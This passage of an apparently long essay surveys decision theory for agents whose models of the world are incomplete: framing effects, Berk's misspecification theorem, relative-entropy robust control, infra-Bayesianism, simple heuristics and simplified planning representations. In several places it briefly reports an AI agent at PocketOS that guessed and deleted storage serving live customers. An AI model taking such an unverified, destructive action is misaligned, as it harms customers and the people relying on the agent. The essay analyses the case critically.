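| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
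| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

The other group saw the numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. These figures are equivalent to those the first group saw, but 18 per cent of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of the second.

"90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are different strings of words, and logic alone doesn't make them equivalent. The equivalence has to be part of what Blume and colleagues call the agent's theory, the statements the agent takes for granted about the world. If a patient's theory contains the equivalence, cancellation requires her to treat the two versions alike. If it doesn't, her states can include some in which only one of the tables is true.

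Suppose a patient's preferences fit the following numbers:

| State | Probability | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tables are true | 0.50 | 62 | 60 |
| Only the survival table is true | 0.25 | 71 | 60 |
| Only the mortality table is true | 0.25 | 50 | 60 |

If she reads the survival table, she rules out the last row. Surgery is then worth (0.5 × 62 + 0.25 × 71) / 0.75 = 65, and she chooses it. If she reads the mortality table, she rules out the middle row instead, which makes surgery worth 58, and she chooses radiation. She maximises expected utility both times, starting from the same probabilities and utilities. If somebody convinces her that the tables are equivalent, only the top row is left, and she chooses surgery whichever table she reads.

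Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability of the states in which exactly one of two equivalent descriptions is true. Here that probability is 0.5. It is hard to believe that anyone consciously assigns that probability to those states, but decision theorists don't usually claim that their representations describe what goes on in someone's head, and Blume and colleagues make the same reservation.

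Blume and colleagues' approach has an advantage for experiments. A researcher who reports that people violate expected utility has usually assumed that they read the question as the same states and outcomes she did, so she is testing that assumption along with expected utility. Cancellation can be tested without the assumption because it applies directly to people's choices between programs. But the approach is very permissive. Blume and colleagues extend it even to agents who miss purely logical equivalences, by allowing states in which a statement and its negation are both true.

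### Making a sentence true

In that theory, "perform surgery" is a basic choice with no internal structure. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) build actions out of sentences too. Their basic actions have the form do(φ), meaning "make φ true". A policy-maker considering raising the minimum wage to $15 compares do(minimum wage = $15) with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing.

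Raising the minimum wage to $15 leaves many things unspecified, such as whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines. Bjorndahl and Halpern specify them with a tool that philosophers use for statements about what would happen if something were true. From each state the world might now be in, the action do(φ) leads to the closest state in which φ is true. Two people can agree that the minimum wage will be $15 and disagree about everything else in the closest state. Under suitable axioms, an agent's preferences among actions determine which states it treats as closest.

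A request to an AI agent often has the same gaps. "Get the database onto the new server" leaves open whether the backup survives and whether customers stay online, so four states would satisfy it. The person who typed it probably means the state in which the backup survives and customers stay online, because that is how things are now. An agent with no term for the backup can distinguish only two states, one with customers online and one with them offline. The theorem also doesn't require the state an agent treats as closest to be the one its action would bring about.

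### Why a longer list of causes makes delay seem likelier

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, study how the listing of possibilities affects their probabilities. In their theory an agent gives each event E a weight ν(E). When it sees a list of events E₁ to Eₙ that covers everything without overlap, it judges the probability of each one to be

P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ))

and it then maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

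Suppose the database agent considers "delay" and "no delay" and gives each a weight of 1, so the probability of delay is 0.50. Somebody then replaces "delay" with three possible causes, a network fault, a locked file and a missing password. If each cause has a weight of 0.6 and "no delay" keeps its weight of 1, the probability of delay rises to 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. A guarantee that pays 100 points if there is a delay was worth 50 points and is now worth about 64, although the agent has no new evidence about the server.

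The effect depends on the weights of the parts not summing to the weight of the whole. If each cause had a weight of one-third, delay would stay at 0.50. Ordinary probabilities always sum correctly, so splitting "script sound" by the weather changed nothing. The same effect can also lower the probability of delay. If the longer list also splits "no delay" into two parts of weight 0.6 each, the probability of delay falls back to 1.8/3.0 = 0.60.

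Ahn and Ergin's theory fits many findings in psychology. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked car mechanics how likely it was that a particular part was stopping a car from starting, and the answers depended on whether the list of possible causes named the part's subcomponents. Fox and Clemen asked business students at Duke how likely recent graduates were to have salaries in various ranges. The students' answers depended heavily on how finely the ranges were divided when they were judging Harvard Law School graduates, but much less when they were judging graduates of their own programme. The effect seems to be weaker when people know the subject well.

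Sometimes a longer list helps by reminding people of real possibilities. The mechanics had surely heard of the faults before, but might have overlooked them. Fox and Rottenstreich's subjects gave different probabilities for Sunday being the hottest day of the week depending on whether they had been thinking of the other days as one group or as Monday, Tuesday and so on. This result is harder to explain in the same way, because the subjects had not forgotten any of the days. An agent that lists six ways to fail and only one way to succeed may therefore become too cautious, just as an agent with a short list may be too bold.

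Ahn and Ergin also point out that it is difficult to make someone disregard an event once it has been mentioned. Someone who compares two health plans, one listing outpatient maternity care and the other family planning visits, has both in mind from then on. Ahn and Ergin propose comparing an agent's preferences under different lists to identify which events it had not foreseen.

### Framing effects that survive full knowledge

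In the examples so far, the agents who respond to wording have all missed something. The patient didn't see that the tables were equivalent, and the mechanics overlooked a fault. Tversky and Koehler, in a passage that Ahn and Ergin quote, called the principle that equivalent descriptions deserve equal treatment "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disputes that it is unassailable. He accepts that people make a mistake when they don't notice that two options are the same, but argues that some framing effects are rational even in people who do notice.

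His favourite example is Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez calls preferences like these quasi-cyclical. He argues that people always choose between outcomes under some description, and that different descriptions bring out different reasons and emotions. When a situation is too complicated for any one description to capture, he thinks it can be right to respond to it in more than one way. He also thinks reframing has practical uses, such as resisting temptation or understanding an opponent.

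Ivanković (2022), who reviewed Bermúdez's book *Frame It Again*, thinks the argument depends on stretching the idea of a framing effect. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) disputes the claim that people choose only between framed outcomes. Agamemnon knows that his two descriptions fit the same outcome, so he can think about that outcome neutrally, and Bermúdez has no good reason to confine Agamemnon's preferences to the descriptions.

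Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez has confused preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Suppose Agamemnon gives obeying the goddess a value of 8, killing his daughter −10 and failing his people −5. He prefers obeying to failing, and failing to killing, as Bermúdez describes. But the sacrifice involves both obeying and killing, so its total value is −2, which is better than the −5 for failing his people. He faces a painful trade-off, but his preferences between the outcomes don't form a cycle.

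Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, reaches a similar conclusion by reading each preference as holding other things being equal. Other things are not equal at Aulis, where the fleet is stuck, so Agamemnon can hold both preferences without conflict. Lau adds that someone who really cares about the frame itself can count it as part of what he is choosing. Equivalent descriptions would still deserve equal treatment, because these would no longer be descriptions of the same thing. (That move has a price, since a sufficiently generous redescription of outcomes can excuse any choice at all.)

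These replies work well if Agamemnon can say how much divine favour would make up for his daughter's life, but perhaps he can't. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, argue that the demand for equal treatment presupposes complete preferences. If Agamemnon has not settled how the sacrifice compares with abandoning the war, he has no fixed ranking that a description could change. Incomplete preferences seem to explain his trouble better than quasi-cyclical ones, which would leave him equally unable to decide. They also fit Blume and colleagues' theory, under which an agent may leave options uncompared but may not treat options differently once it accepts that they are equivalent.

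*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* goes further and denies that logical equivalence is a general norm of rational behaviour. An everyday example supports this. A coach who says that a player misses 60 per cent of his shots probably thinks less of him than a coach who says that he makes 40 per cent, so a listener who reacts to the difference is using evidence about what the coach thinks. But then the two descriptions convey different facts, and the listener's reaction isn't a framing effect.

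### Whether any frame can be mistaken

If states and outcomes belong to the agent, we need to explain how the agent could get them wrong. Some cases are easy to explain because the agent has its own reason to change. It can violate cancellation, or its theory can lack an equivalence that the agent accepts as soon as somebody points it out.

Disagreements between agents are harder to resolve. Blume and colleagues imagine two investors, one of whom judges Google shares by their price relative to earnings and the other by astrological tables. They can trade with each other without understanding each other's vocabulary. If both satisfy cancellation, both count as maximising expected utility. We can't use the measure of framing bias to decide between them, because it depends on the theory of whoever applies it, and the astrologer could use it to argue that the other investor is biased.

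Ahn and Ergin do call one frame a mistake. The mathematician d'Alembert thought that the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3. He listed three possibilities (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads) and treated them as equally likely. He would have reached the right answer, 3/4, if he had split the first possibility into heads-heads and heads-tails. But he could also have reached it by keeping his three possibilities and giving them weights of 2, 1 and 1. His mistake was to weight them equally, which is wrong because of how coins fall, and that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the tosses.

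Someone who thinks that people invent their categories can accept this, because people may decide what counts as a state without deciding which state is actual or what follows from it. But a missing category may not show in an agent's preferences. Without a test for whether the storage served live customers, the agent at PocketOS could still have had preferences that satisfied cancellation, and deleting the storage could have had the highest expected utility over the states the agent could express.

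Shafer's version of the view gives better grounds for criticising that decision. The comparison with a game of chance was bad because a gambler knows what each ball pays, while the agent had not checked what the deletion would do. But recognising this requires knowledge of the storage that comes from outside the agent's frame. So the claim that only the person or program that made a frame can judge it seems too strong. It is more plausible that many different descriptions would have worked, as long as each took the live customers into account, and that nothing about the storage made one of them the correct one.

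## The view that every model is wrong and the decision rule must allow for it

The third group of theorists, mostly economists and statisticians, asks what happens when an agent keeps learning from a list of models that doesn't include the true one, and whether a different decision rule could protect the agent.

### Becoming certain of the wrong coin

Much of this work builds on a theorem from Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). It concerns an agent that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule but has left the truth off its list. As evidence accumulates, the agent's beliefs concentrate on whichever model is closest to the truth. The measure of distance is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities are p and the model's are q, it is

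R(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Relative entropy is zero when the model is exactly right. It grows when the model gives low probabilities to things that happen often, and it is infinite if the model rules out something that does happen.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and an agent considers only two models, one in which the chance of heads is 30 per cent and one in which it is 80 per cent. It initially gives them equal probability.

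| Model | Relative entropy |
|---|---|
| 30% heads | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192 |
| 80% heads | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 |

The 80 per cent model is closer. Each head multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Six heads and four tails therefore multiply the odds by about 2.4. A hundred tosses in the same proportion take them to about 6,200 to 1, which leaves the agent almost certain that the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time.

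A bookmaker then offers tickets that cost 0.70 and pay 1 if the coin lands heads. The agent values each ticket at 0.80, so it buys them expecting to gain 0.10 on each. Each ticket is really worth 0.60, so the agent loses 0.10 on average. An agent that believed the 30 per cent model would have sold tickets instead and gained an average of 0.10 on each, even though that model fits the data worse.

The losses don't correct the error. In a thousand tosses, 600 heads is almost 16 standard deviations below what the 80 per cent model predicts, and any ordinary statistical test would reject that model. But Bayes' rule only compares the models on the list with each other, and the 30 per cent model fits the tosses even worse.

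Beliefs don't always settle. If the coin landed heads about 56.1 per cent of the time, the two models would fit equally well, and the odds between them would drift up and down for ever. Berk also gave an example in which beliefs never converge. Forty years later, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that, under conditions on the models and the prior, beliefs also concentrate near the closest models when the agent has infinitely many parameters to learn.

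Berk's theorem leaves open which of several equally good models the agent will come to believe. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, answers this with the example of a worker whose career has stalled. In the worker's model, her results depend on her ability and her circumstances, and two explanations fit perfectly. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or her ability and her circumstances each have one particular value and cancel out. Jin proves that the worker ends up blaming her ability, because the first explanation holds along a line of parameter values and the second only at a single point. The values that fit almost as well form a strip around the line and a small disc around the point. With four times as much data, the strip's area halves and the disc's falls to a quarter, so the odds in favour of self-blame double.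 Jin applies the same result to agents that act on the predictions of a neural network, such as a large language model, because many settings of a network's parameters give identical predictions.

### When the agent's own acts produce the evidence

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent bets, but many acts change what an agent goes on to observe. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a stable state for such cases. An agent is in Berk–Nash equilibrium if its act is the best one given its belief, and its belief puts all its weight on the models that best fit the data this act produces. They prove that if behaviour settles down at all, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. (The definition also covers several agents who respond to one another, hence "Nash".)

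One of their cases is a worker who pays progressive tax but thinks that tax is a fixed percentage of income. Suppose the tax on an income of x thousand dollars is x²/200 thousand, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing the same amount again. She would do best to earn 50, which leaves her 50 − 12.5 − 12.5 = 25. At that income she pays 25 per cent of her income in tax, but would pay 50 cents on the next dollar. She assumes the next dollar is also taxed at 25 per cent, so she works more. Her average rate then rises, and she stops at an income of about 66.7, where the rate she believes in equals her average rate of one-third. After tax and effort, she is left with 22.2.

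A different wrong model would have done her no harm. If she thinks that tax is a fixed sum plus a constant percentage, the best fit gives her the correct rate on the next dollar at whatever income she earns, so she earns 50. She is still wrong about the tax on other incomes, but her decision doesn't depend on that.

Another case comes from a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance. Each performance is independent of the last, so her comments have no effect, but she assumes that students would perform the same way again without them. The students she criticises mostly did badly by chance and do better next time, while those she praises do worse. She concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, undeserved comments hurt her reputation in proportion to how far the performance was from average.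 If the harm is twice that distance, she ends up criticising everyone less than 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, or about 81 per cent of her students. She criticises more of them when the harm is smaller.

An agent's actions can also undermine its beliefs. Suppose a monopolist can charge 2, and sell 34 units, or charge 10, and sell 2 units. It assumes that demand falls in a straight line, but the lines it considers don't include the one through both points. After it charges 2 for a while, the best-fitting line predicts ten sales at a price of 10, which would bring in 100 instead of 68. It raises the price and sells two units, and every line that fits those sales makes a price of 2 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36.

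A learning algorithm can similarly stay wrong. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a model at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. When none of the agent's models is true, its beliefs quickly concentrate on the models closest to the truth, but may keep shifting among them. The average loss per round then no longer shrinks towards zero. In simulations it stayed roughly constant, though Dai found it fairly robust compared with the loss under a correct model.

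### Penalising departures from the model

An agent that expects its models to be wrong could decide not to trust them completely. Hansen and Sargent (2001) developed this idea for economics from engineers' work on control systems. They imagine an opponent who can change the model's probabilities to hurt the agent, but who pays a price that rises with the relative entropy between the changed probabilities and the original ones. The agent picks the act that does best against this opponent. If q is the model and u the utility of an act's outcomes, the act is worth

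V = min over p of { E_p[u] + L × R(p‖q) }

where E_p[u] is expected utility calculated with the opponent's probabilities p. The number L sets the price. If L is high, changes are expensive and the agent more or less trusts its model. If L is low, the agent is cautious.

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to each p(s), keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. This gives

p(s) = q(s) × exp(−u(s)/L) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(−u/L)]

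so the opponent moves probability towards states with low utility. With these probabilities, u(s) + L × ln(p(s)/q(s)) equals −L × ln Z in every state, and the average is therefore the same number:

V = −L × ln E_q[exp(−u/L)]

In tens of points, the database agent's original options were migrating tonight, with a 90 per cent chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, and migrating next week, for a sure 8.

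| | Opponent's probability of getting nothing | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust in the model | 10% | 9 | Gamble |
| L = 20 | 15% | −20 × ln(0.9 × e^(−0.5) + 0.1) = 8.74 | Gamble |
| L = 5 | 45% | −5 × ln(0.9 × e^(−2) + 0.1) = 7.53 | Sure 8 |

The choice changes at an L of about 6.6. With a single model, maximising V is the same as maximising the expected value of −exp(−u/L), so an observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether it is cautious because it imagines an opponent or because it trusts its model fully and dislikes risk.

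*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to agents with several models and derives it from conditions on preferences. In this theory, an agent firmly prefers one act to another only if the preference holds under every model on its list, after allowing for that model's possible errors. When the models rank the acts differently, the agent must still choose. A condition called caution then makes it take a sure outcome unless the uncertain act is better under every model. The resulting rule penalises probabilities by their distance from the nearest model. If relative entropy measures that distance, the agent calculates V for each model and uses the lowest value.

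The agent's decision also depends on the measure of distance. An earlier version of the paper (2020) includes another measure, under which an act is usually worth its expected utility minus its variance divided by 2L. The gamble above has a variance of 9, so at L = 5 it is worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, and the agent takes it after all.

If L is infinite, the agent considers no probabilities beyond those of its models and judges each act by its worst expected utility among them. It still guards against ambiguity, but not against misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines ambiguity as not knowing which model on the list is correct. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) also treats the two separately, using a relative-entropy correction for misspecification. The coin agent got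 into trouble because Bayes' rule had all but eliminated one of its two models. If it had kept both in play, guarding against ambiguity would have been enough to protect it. At a price of 0.70, buying a ticket loses 0.40 on average under the 30 per cent model and selling one loses 0.10 under the 80 per cent model, so the agent would have done neither.

### How much to distrust a model

The rule needs a value for L, and Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets experience supply it. The agent compares how well its best model has fitted its observations with how well a much wider set of probabilities could have fitted them. It then sets L to a constant c divided by the average gap per observation. The worse its models do, the less it trusts them. (Lanzani uses a weighted average of the models' values instead of the lowest.)

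His example is a bettor who considers only 90 and 40 per cent heads when the true figure is 60. A correct guess wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the bettor can also sit out. An ordinary Bayesian comes to believe the 40 per cent model, bets on tails for ever, and loses 0.2 a round. Under Lanzani's rule the gap settles at the relative entropy of the 40 per cent model, about 0.081. With c = 0.1, L is 1.23, and a bet on tails is worth

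−1.23 × ln(0.6 × e^(−0.81) + 0.4 × e^(0.81)) = −0.19

so the bettor sits out. With c above 0.2 he would go on betting.

Lanzani proves that for some c the agent earns, in the long run, nearly as much as it could have guaranteed itself, and does nearly as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right. Rules that are always more forgiving or always stricter fail one of these standards in some problems. He presents the rule as a way to follow Savage, since the agent reasons within a small world but keeps testing how well that world fits. But the right c varies from problem to problem, and the proof requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The rule can also make an agent alternate between safe and bold acts. When the models explain the results of a safe act well, the agent regains confidence in them and tries a bolder act. The models explain those results badly,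 so it returns to the safe act. Lanzani finds this pattern in the history of monetary policy.

Caution doesn't always change what an agent should do. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) applies the same kind of penalty to the problem of estimating a quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, from a model that may be wrong, perhaps because the trial drew its patients from the wrong population or staff ignored the protocol. If the researcher wants to minimise squared error and has no information about the form of the mistake, the standard method (maximum likelihood) is still optimal in large samples. The estimate should change only if the researcher has some information about the mistake, such as limits on how far certain averages in the data could be off. For the database agent, however, even a vague distrust of the model can change the choice, because one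 of its acts is more exposed to error than the other.

### What no penalty can put back

Relative entropy is infinite whenever p gives weight to something that q rules out, so the opponent never uses such a p, however small the penalty per unit of relative entropy. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define a broad class of distance measures with this property, which includes both of the measures above. An agent that uses one of these measures to allow for its model being wrong can change the weights of the states on its list, but it can't add a state.

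In the database example, the agent's first table left out the state in which the backup is lost, which is worth −60 in these units. As L falls towards zero, the value of migrating tonight falls from 9 towards 0, the worst outcome in the table, but no lower. Adding the missing state with a probability of 2 per cent lowers the value at L = 5 from 7.53 to about −40.

At L = 5 the agent waits anyway, which is the right choice, but only because the missing danger happened to affect the act that already looked risky. If an act leads to the same outcome in every state the agent considers, V equals the utility of that outcome for any L. If the agent at PocketOS assumed that deleting the storage would fix the credential problem and do nothing else, even the most cautious version of this rule would have assigned the deletion the full utility of that outcome.

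The theories of learning also exclude events to which all of the agent's models give zero probability. Esponda and Pouzo assume that at least one of the models gives some probability to everything that can happen, and Lanzani assumes that all of them do. Without such an assumption, Bayes' rule can require the agent to divide by zero, and the agent then has to find a new model some other way.

### Models that predict only part of the world

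An AI agent is especially unlikely to have a complete and correct model because it is part of the world it acts in, along with people and other programs that react to it, and it can't store a full description of something larger than itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment, began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory for such agents, in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set contains every distribution that fits what the hypothesis claims, and the agent values an act by its worst expected utility over the set.

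A hypothesis can therefore leave most of the world unspecified. Suppose an agent is predicting a string of digits in which every second digit is 1 and the rest come from a process too complicated for it to model. Any complete model on its list will be false, and even the closest one may not be very useful. But "every second digit is 1" is true, and an agent that can hold this partial hypothesis can learn to get as much reward as the hypothesis guarantees.

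The mathematics concerns how quickly an agent can learn such guarantees. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) treats repeated choice among fixed options as a game against an opponent who picks distributions from a given set. It gives an algorithm and limits how far the algorithm's reward can fall short of the guaranteed value. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers problems in which acts also change the agent's situation. Each hypothesis in one family it considers specifies a single recommended act for each situation and a minimum average, under that act, for the reward plus some measure of where the agent ends up. The hypothesis makes no predictions about the other acts.

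This partly solves the problem of the missing state. Suppose the database agent's hypothesis predicts that a rehearsed migration loses no data, but predicts nothing about unrehearsed ones. The agent must then give migrating tonight without a rehearsal the lowest score on its scale, so it rehearses. The agent at PocketOS could have avoided the deletion in the same way without thinking of live customers, but only if it had recognised that it couldn't predict what the deletion would do. By its own later account, it guessed. The method also fails if an agent's hypotheses predict too little. If they predict nothing about what any act would do, every act gets the lowest score and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

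The theory is only beginning to produce working agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case, where the approach aims to do well. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines whether agents can do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time.

### Binmore on large worlds

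Other critics doubt that a better formula is the right response. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), Binmore confines Bayesian theory to small worlds, where a person can ask herself in advance what she would believe after every possible piece of evidence. Her answers will conflict at first, and she can adjust them until they all follow from a single set of starting probabilities. She does the real learning while making these adjustments, and applying Bayes' rule as the evidence arrives only carries out judgments she has already made. In a large world she can't list the possible evidence, so she can't make these adjustments. She can still choose some starting probabilities and be consistent, but she has no reason to think they are any good.

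Binmore nevertheless proposed a way to handle events that have no ordinary probability, in *A Minimal Extension of Bayesian Decision Theory* (2016). For each one, the agent finds the most probable event inside it that has an ordinary probability, and the least probable such event that contains it. The probabilities of these two events are the original event's lower and upper probabilities. The Hurwicz criterion is one way to combine them, by taking a weighted average.

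Ellsberg's urn, which Formenti uses to introduce ambiguity, is the standard test. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Red has a probability of one-third, while black has a lower probability of zero and an upper probability of two-thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. The criterion reproduces this preference if it gives the lower probability more weight than the upper. For instance, a weight of 0.7 on the lower probability gives black 0.2. But Binmore argues that only equal weights are rational under this criterion, and they give black one-third, which makes the agent indifferent between red and black. Formenti disagrees and thinks the preference for known odds is defensible, at least when the stakes are high.

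The disagreement affects how an agent should treat a known danger whose probability it doesn't know. Suppose the database agent knows that the script has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty but doesn't know how often a fault would also destroy the backup. Migrating tonight is then worth between 30 and 90 points. If the agent weights these two figures equally, migrating is worth 60, so it waits for the certain 80. A more cautious weighting makes migrating worth even less. The agent would migrate tonight only if it gave the 30 a weight below one-sixth.

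With equal weights, the agent treats losing the backup as a 5 per cent risk, although it has no evidence for that figure. Formenti reports that Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler raise a similar objection to the old rule of treating unknown cases as equally likely. They object that the rule doesn't distinguish equal probabilities supported by evidence from those that merely reflect ignorance.

### Simple rules

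The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer draws the more radical conclusion that in large worlds people often do better with a simple rule that ignores most of the information they have. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), he and Henry Brighton base the argument on a standard result in statistics. A method's average squared error in prediction is the sum of its squared bias (how far off it is on average), its variance (how much its answers change from one sample to another) and noise that no method can remove. A flexible method has little bias, but with little data it has high variance. A rule with nothing to estimate has no variance, so it can predict better than a flexible method even if it is biased.

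The best-known evidence comes from investment. The economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return, given the average return of each asset and how the returns vary together. With 25 assets, this requires estimating 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances. A simpler method is to divide the money equally among the assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared equal shares with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of data, and none of the 14 was consistently better. They calculated that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

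Defenders of optimisation replied that the comparison was unfair. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) blamed the short samples used to estimate average returns, and found that optimised portfolios did better than equal shares when they used more sensible estimates. Kirby and Ostdiek (*It's All in the Timing*, 2012) argued that the test had made the optimisers target overly ambitious returns, which magnified their errors. They designed less aggressive methods that beat equal shares even after trading costs. Tu and Zhou (*Markowitz Meets Talmud*, 2011) mixed equal shares with optimised portfolios and usually did better than with either alone.

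These replies narrow Gigerenzer's claim without refuting it. Equal shares are hard to beat when data are scarce, but an optimiser that accounts for its own estimation errors can beat them. It is also unclear how much the result has to do with large worlds. DeMiguel and colleagues derived the figure of 3,000 months by assuming returns follow a fixed, well-behaved pattern, so the optimiser had the right kind of model and lacked only data. The calculation doesn't cover cases where markets behave in ways that no model allowed for.

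*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) supports simple rules on different grounds, with a theoretical result about limited memory. An agent tries to work out which of N states is true, but its memory can hold only M different positions. Leung calls the world small if N is small relative to M. In a very small world, the best use of this memory leads to nearly the same choices as Bayes' rule. In a big world, it can be best to ignore some states completely and use the memory to tell the others apart, especially if the ignored states are unlikely or hard to detect. For example, someone fairly sure of his own ability may do best to learn only about his teammate's, and will then never blame himself however badly the team does. Two people with different amounts of memory can watch the same evidence forever and still disagree, even if they started with the same beliefs.

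In this theory, the agent's designer knows all N states and chooses which to ignore. The same justification doesn't apply to an agent that leaves out a state it never thought of, even though the two agents would behave alike.

Simple rules also depend on how someone describes the options. An equal split over four share funds and one bond fund puts 80 per cent of the money in shares, while an equal split between "shares" and "bonds" puts 50 per cent there. Markowitz himself is said to have divided his retirement savings equally between shares and bonds, which means he must first have treated his options as those two categories.

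## The view that an agent should choose its problem description for its usefulness and revise it

Anyone who splits savings equally between shares and bonds has already decided to ignore the differences between shares. The fourth group of theorists judges such a simplification by how good the resulting choices are and how much effort it takes.

A problem description can meet this standard and fail Savage's. The database agent's first table left out the possible loss of the backup, so the agent chose to migrate tonight instead of waiting, which cost it two points, or about $200. If finding out about the backup would have cost $300 in staff time, the agent was better off using the first table, even though waiting was the better choice in the grand world.

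### What a simplification is worth

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, put this idea into a formula and tested it on people. They call a simplified model of a task a construal. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the plan that looks best in the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and C(c) is the cost of holding the construal in mind, at one unit for each thing it includes. The person makes the plan in the simplified model, but the real world determines its score. Someone who thinks about the coffee table and forgets the couch may plan to drag the table across the room, and the plan looks fine until she backs into the couch.

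In the small maze below, a person has to get from S to G, moving one square at a time up, down or sideways. The letters A, B and C mark three obstacles.

```
.  .  B  .  .  C  C
.  .  B  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  A  .  .  G
.  .  .  A  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Each move costs 1, and a plan that ends up against an obstacle scores −100.

| Obstacles in mind | Plan | Real result | Cost of construal | Value |
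|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight across, 6 moves | Stuck at A: −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | Over the top of A, 8 moves | Stuck at B: −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Under A, 10 moves | Arrives: −10 | 2 | −12 |
| A, B and C | Under A, 10 moves | Arrives: −10 | 3 | −13 |

The best construal includes both A and B. Any construal that omits A produces a route that runs straight into it. B matters because it blocks the shorter route over the top, even though the best route runs along the bottom row and never goes near B.

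In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula favours. People might just have remembered whatever they passed, so another experiment used mazes with obstacles like B, which are important but far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people said which of two places an obstacle had been in. The formula predicted both their accuracy and confidence.

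Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One looked at them as patterns, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. What these groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people hovered a mouse over them, and people tended to reveal the ones the formula favours.

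Ho and colleagues concluded that people balance complexity and usefulness optimally. Later work supports the claim that people simplify selectively, but it casts doubt on "optimally". Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of these datasets and added a third. They found that irrelevant obstacles got into people's picture of the maze when they were close to relevant ones. Averaging the formula's prediction for each obstacle with those for its neighbours fitted all three datasets better. People also moved faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the formula's prediction, which is awkward if the formula describes the best way to plan. (Nearly everyone did well on these mazes, so performance had little room to vary.)

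*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that people start with almost nothing in mind, imagine carrying out a plan, and add an object only when the imagined movement is about to run into it. In two of Ho and colleagues' mouse experiments, this account's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what people revealed, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the value formula.

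Chen and colleagues then designed a task for which the two accounts make different predictions. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing through a set of obstacles. The ball was sure to hit some of these obstacles, but they didn't affect which bucket it reached. The value formula leaves such obstacles out, yet people remembered them well. The just-in-time account's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the value formula's at −0.65. People seem to represent the obstacles their imagined ball hits, including those that don't change the answer.

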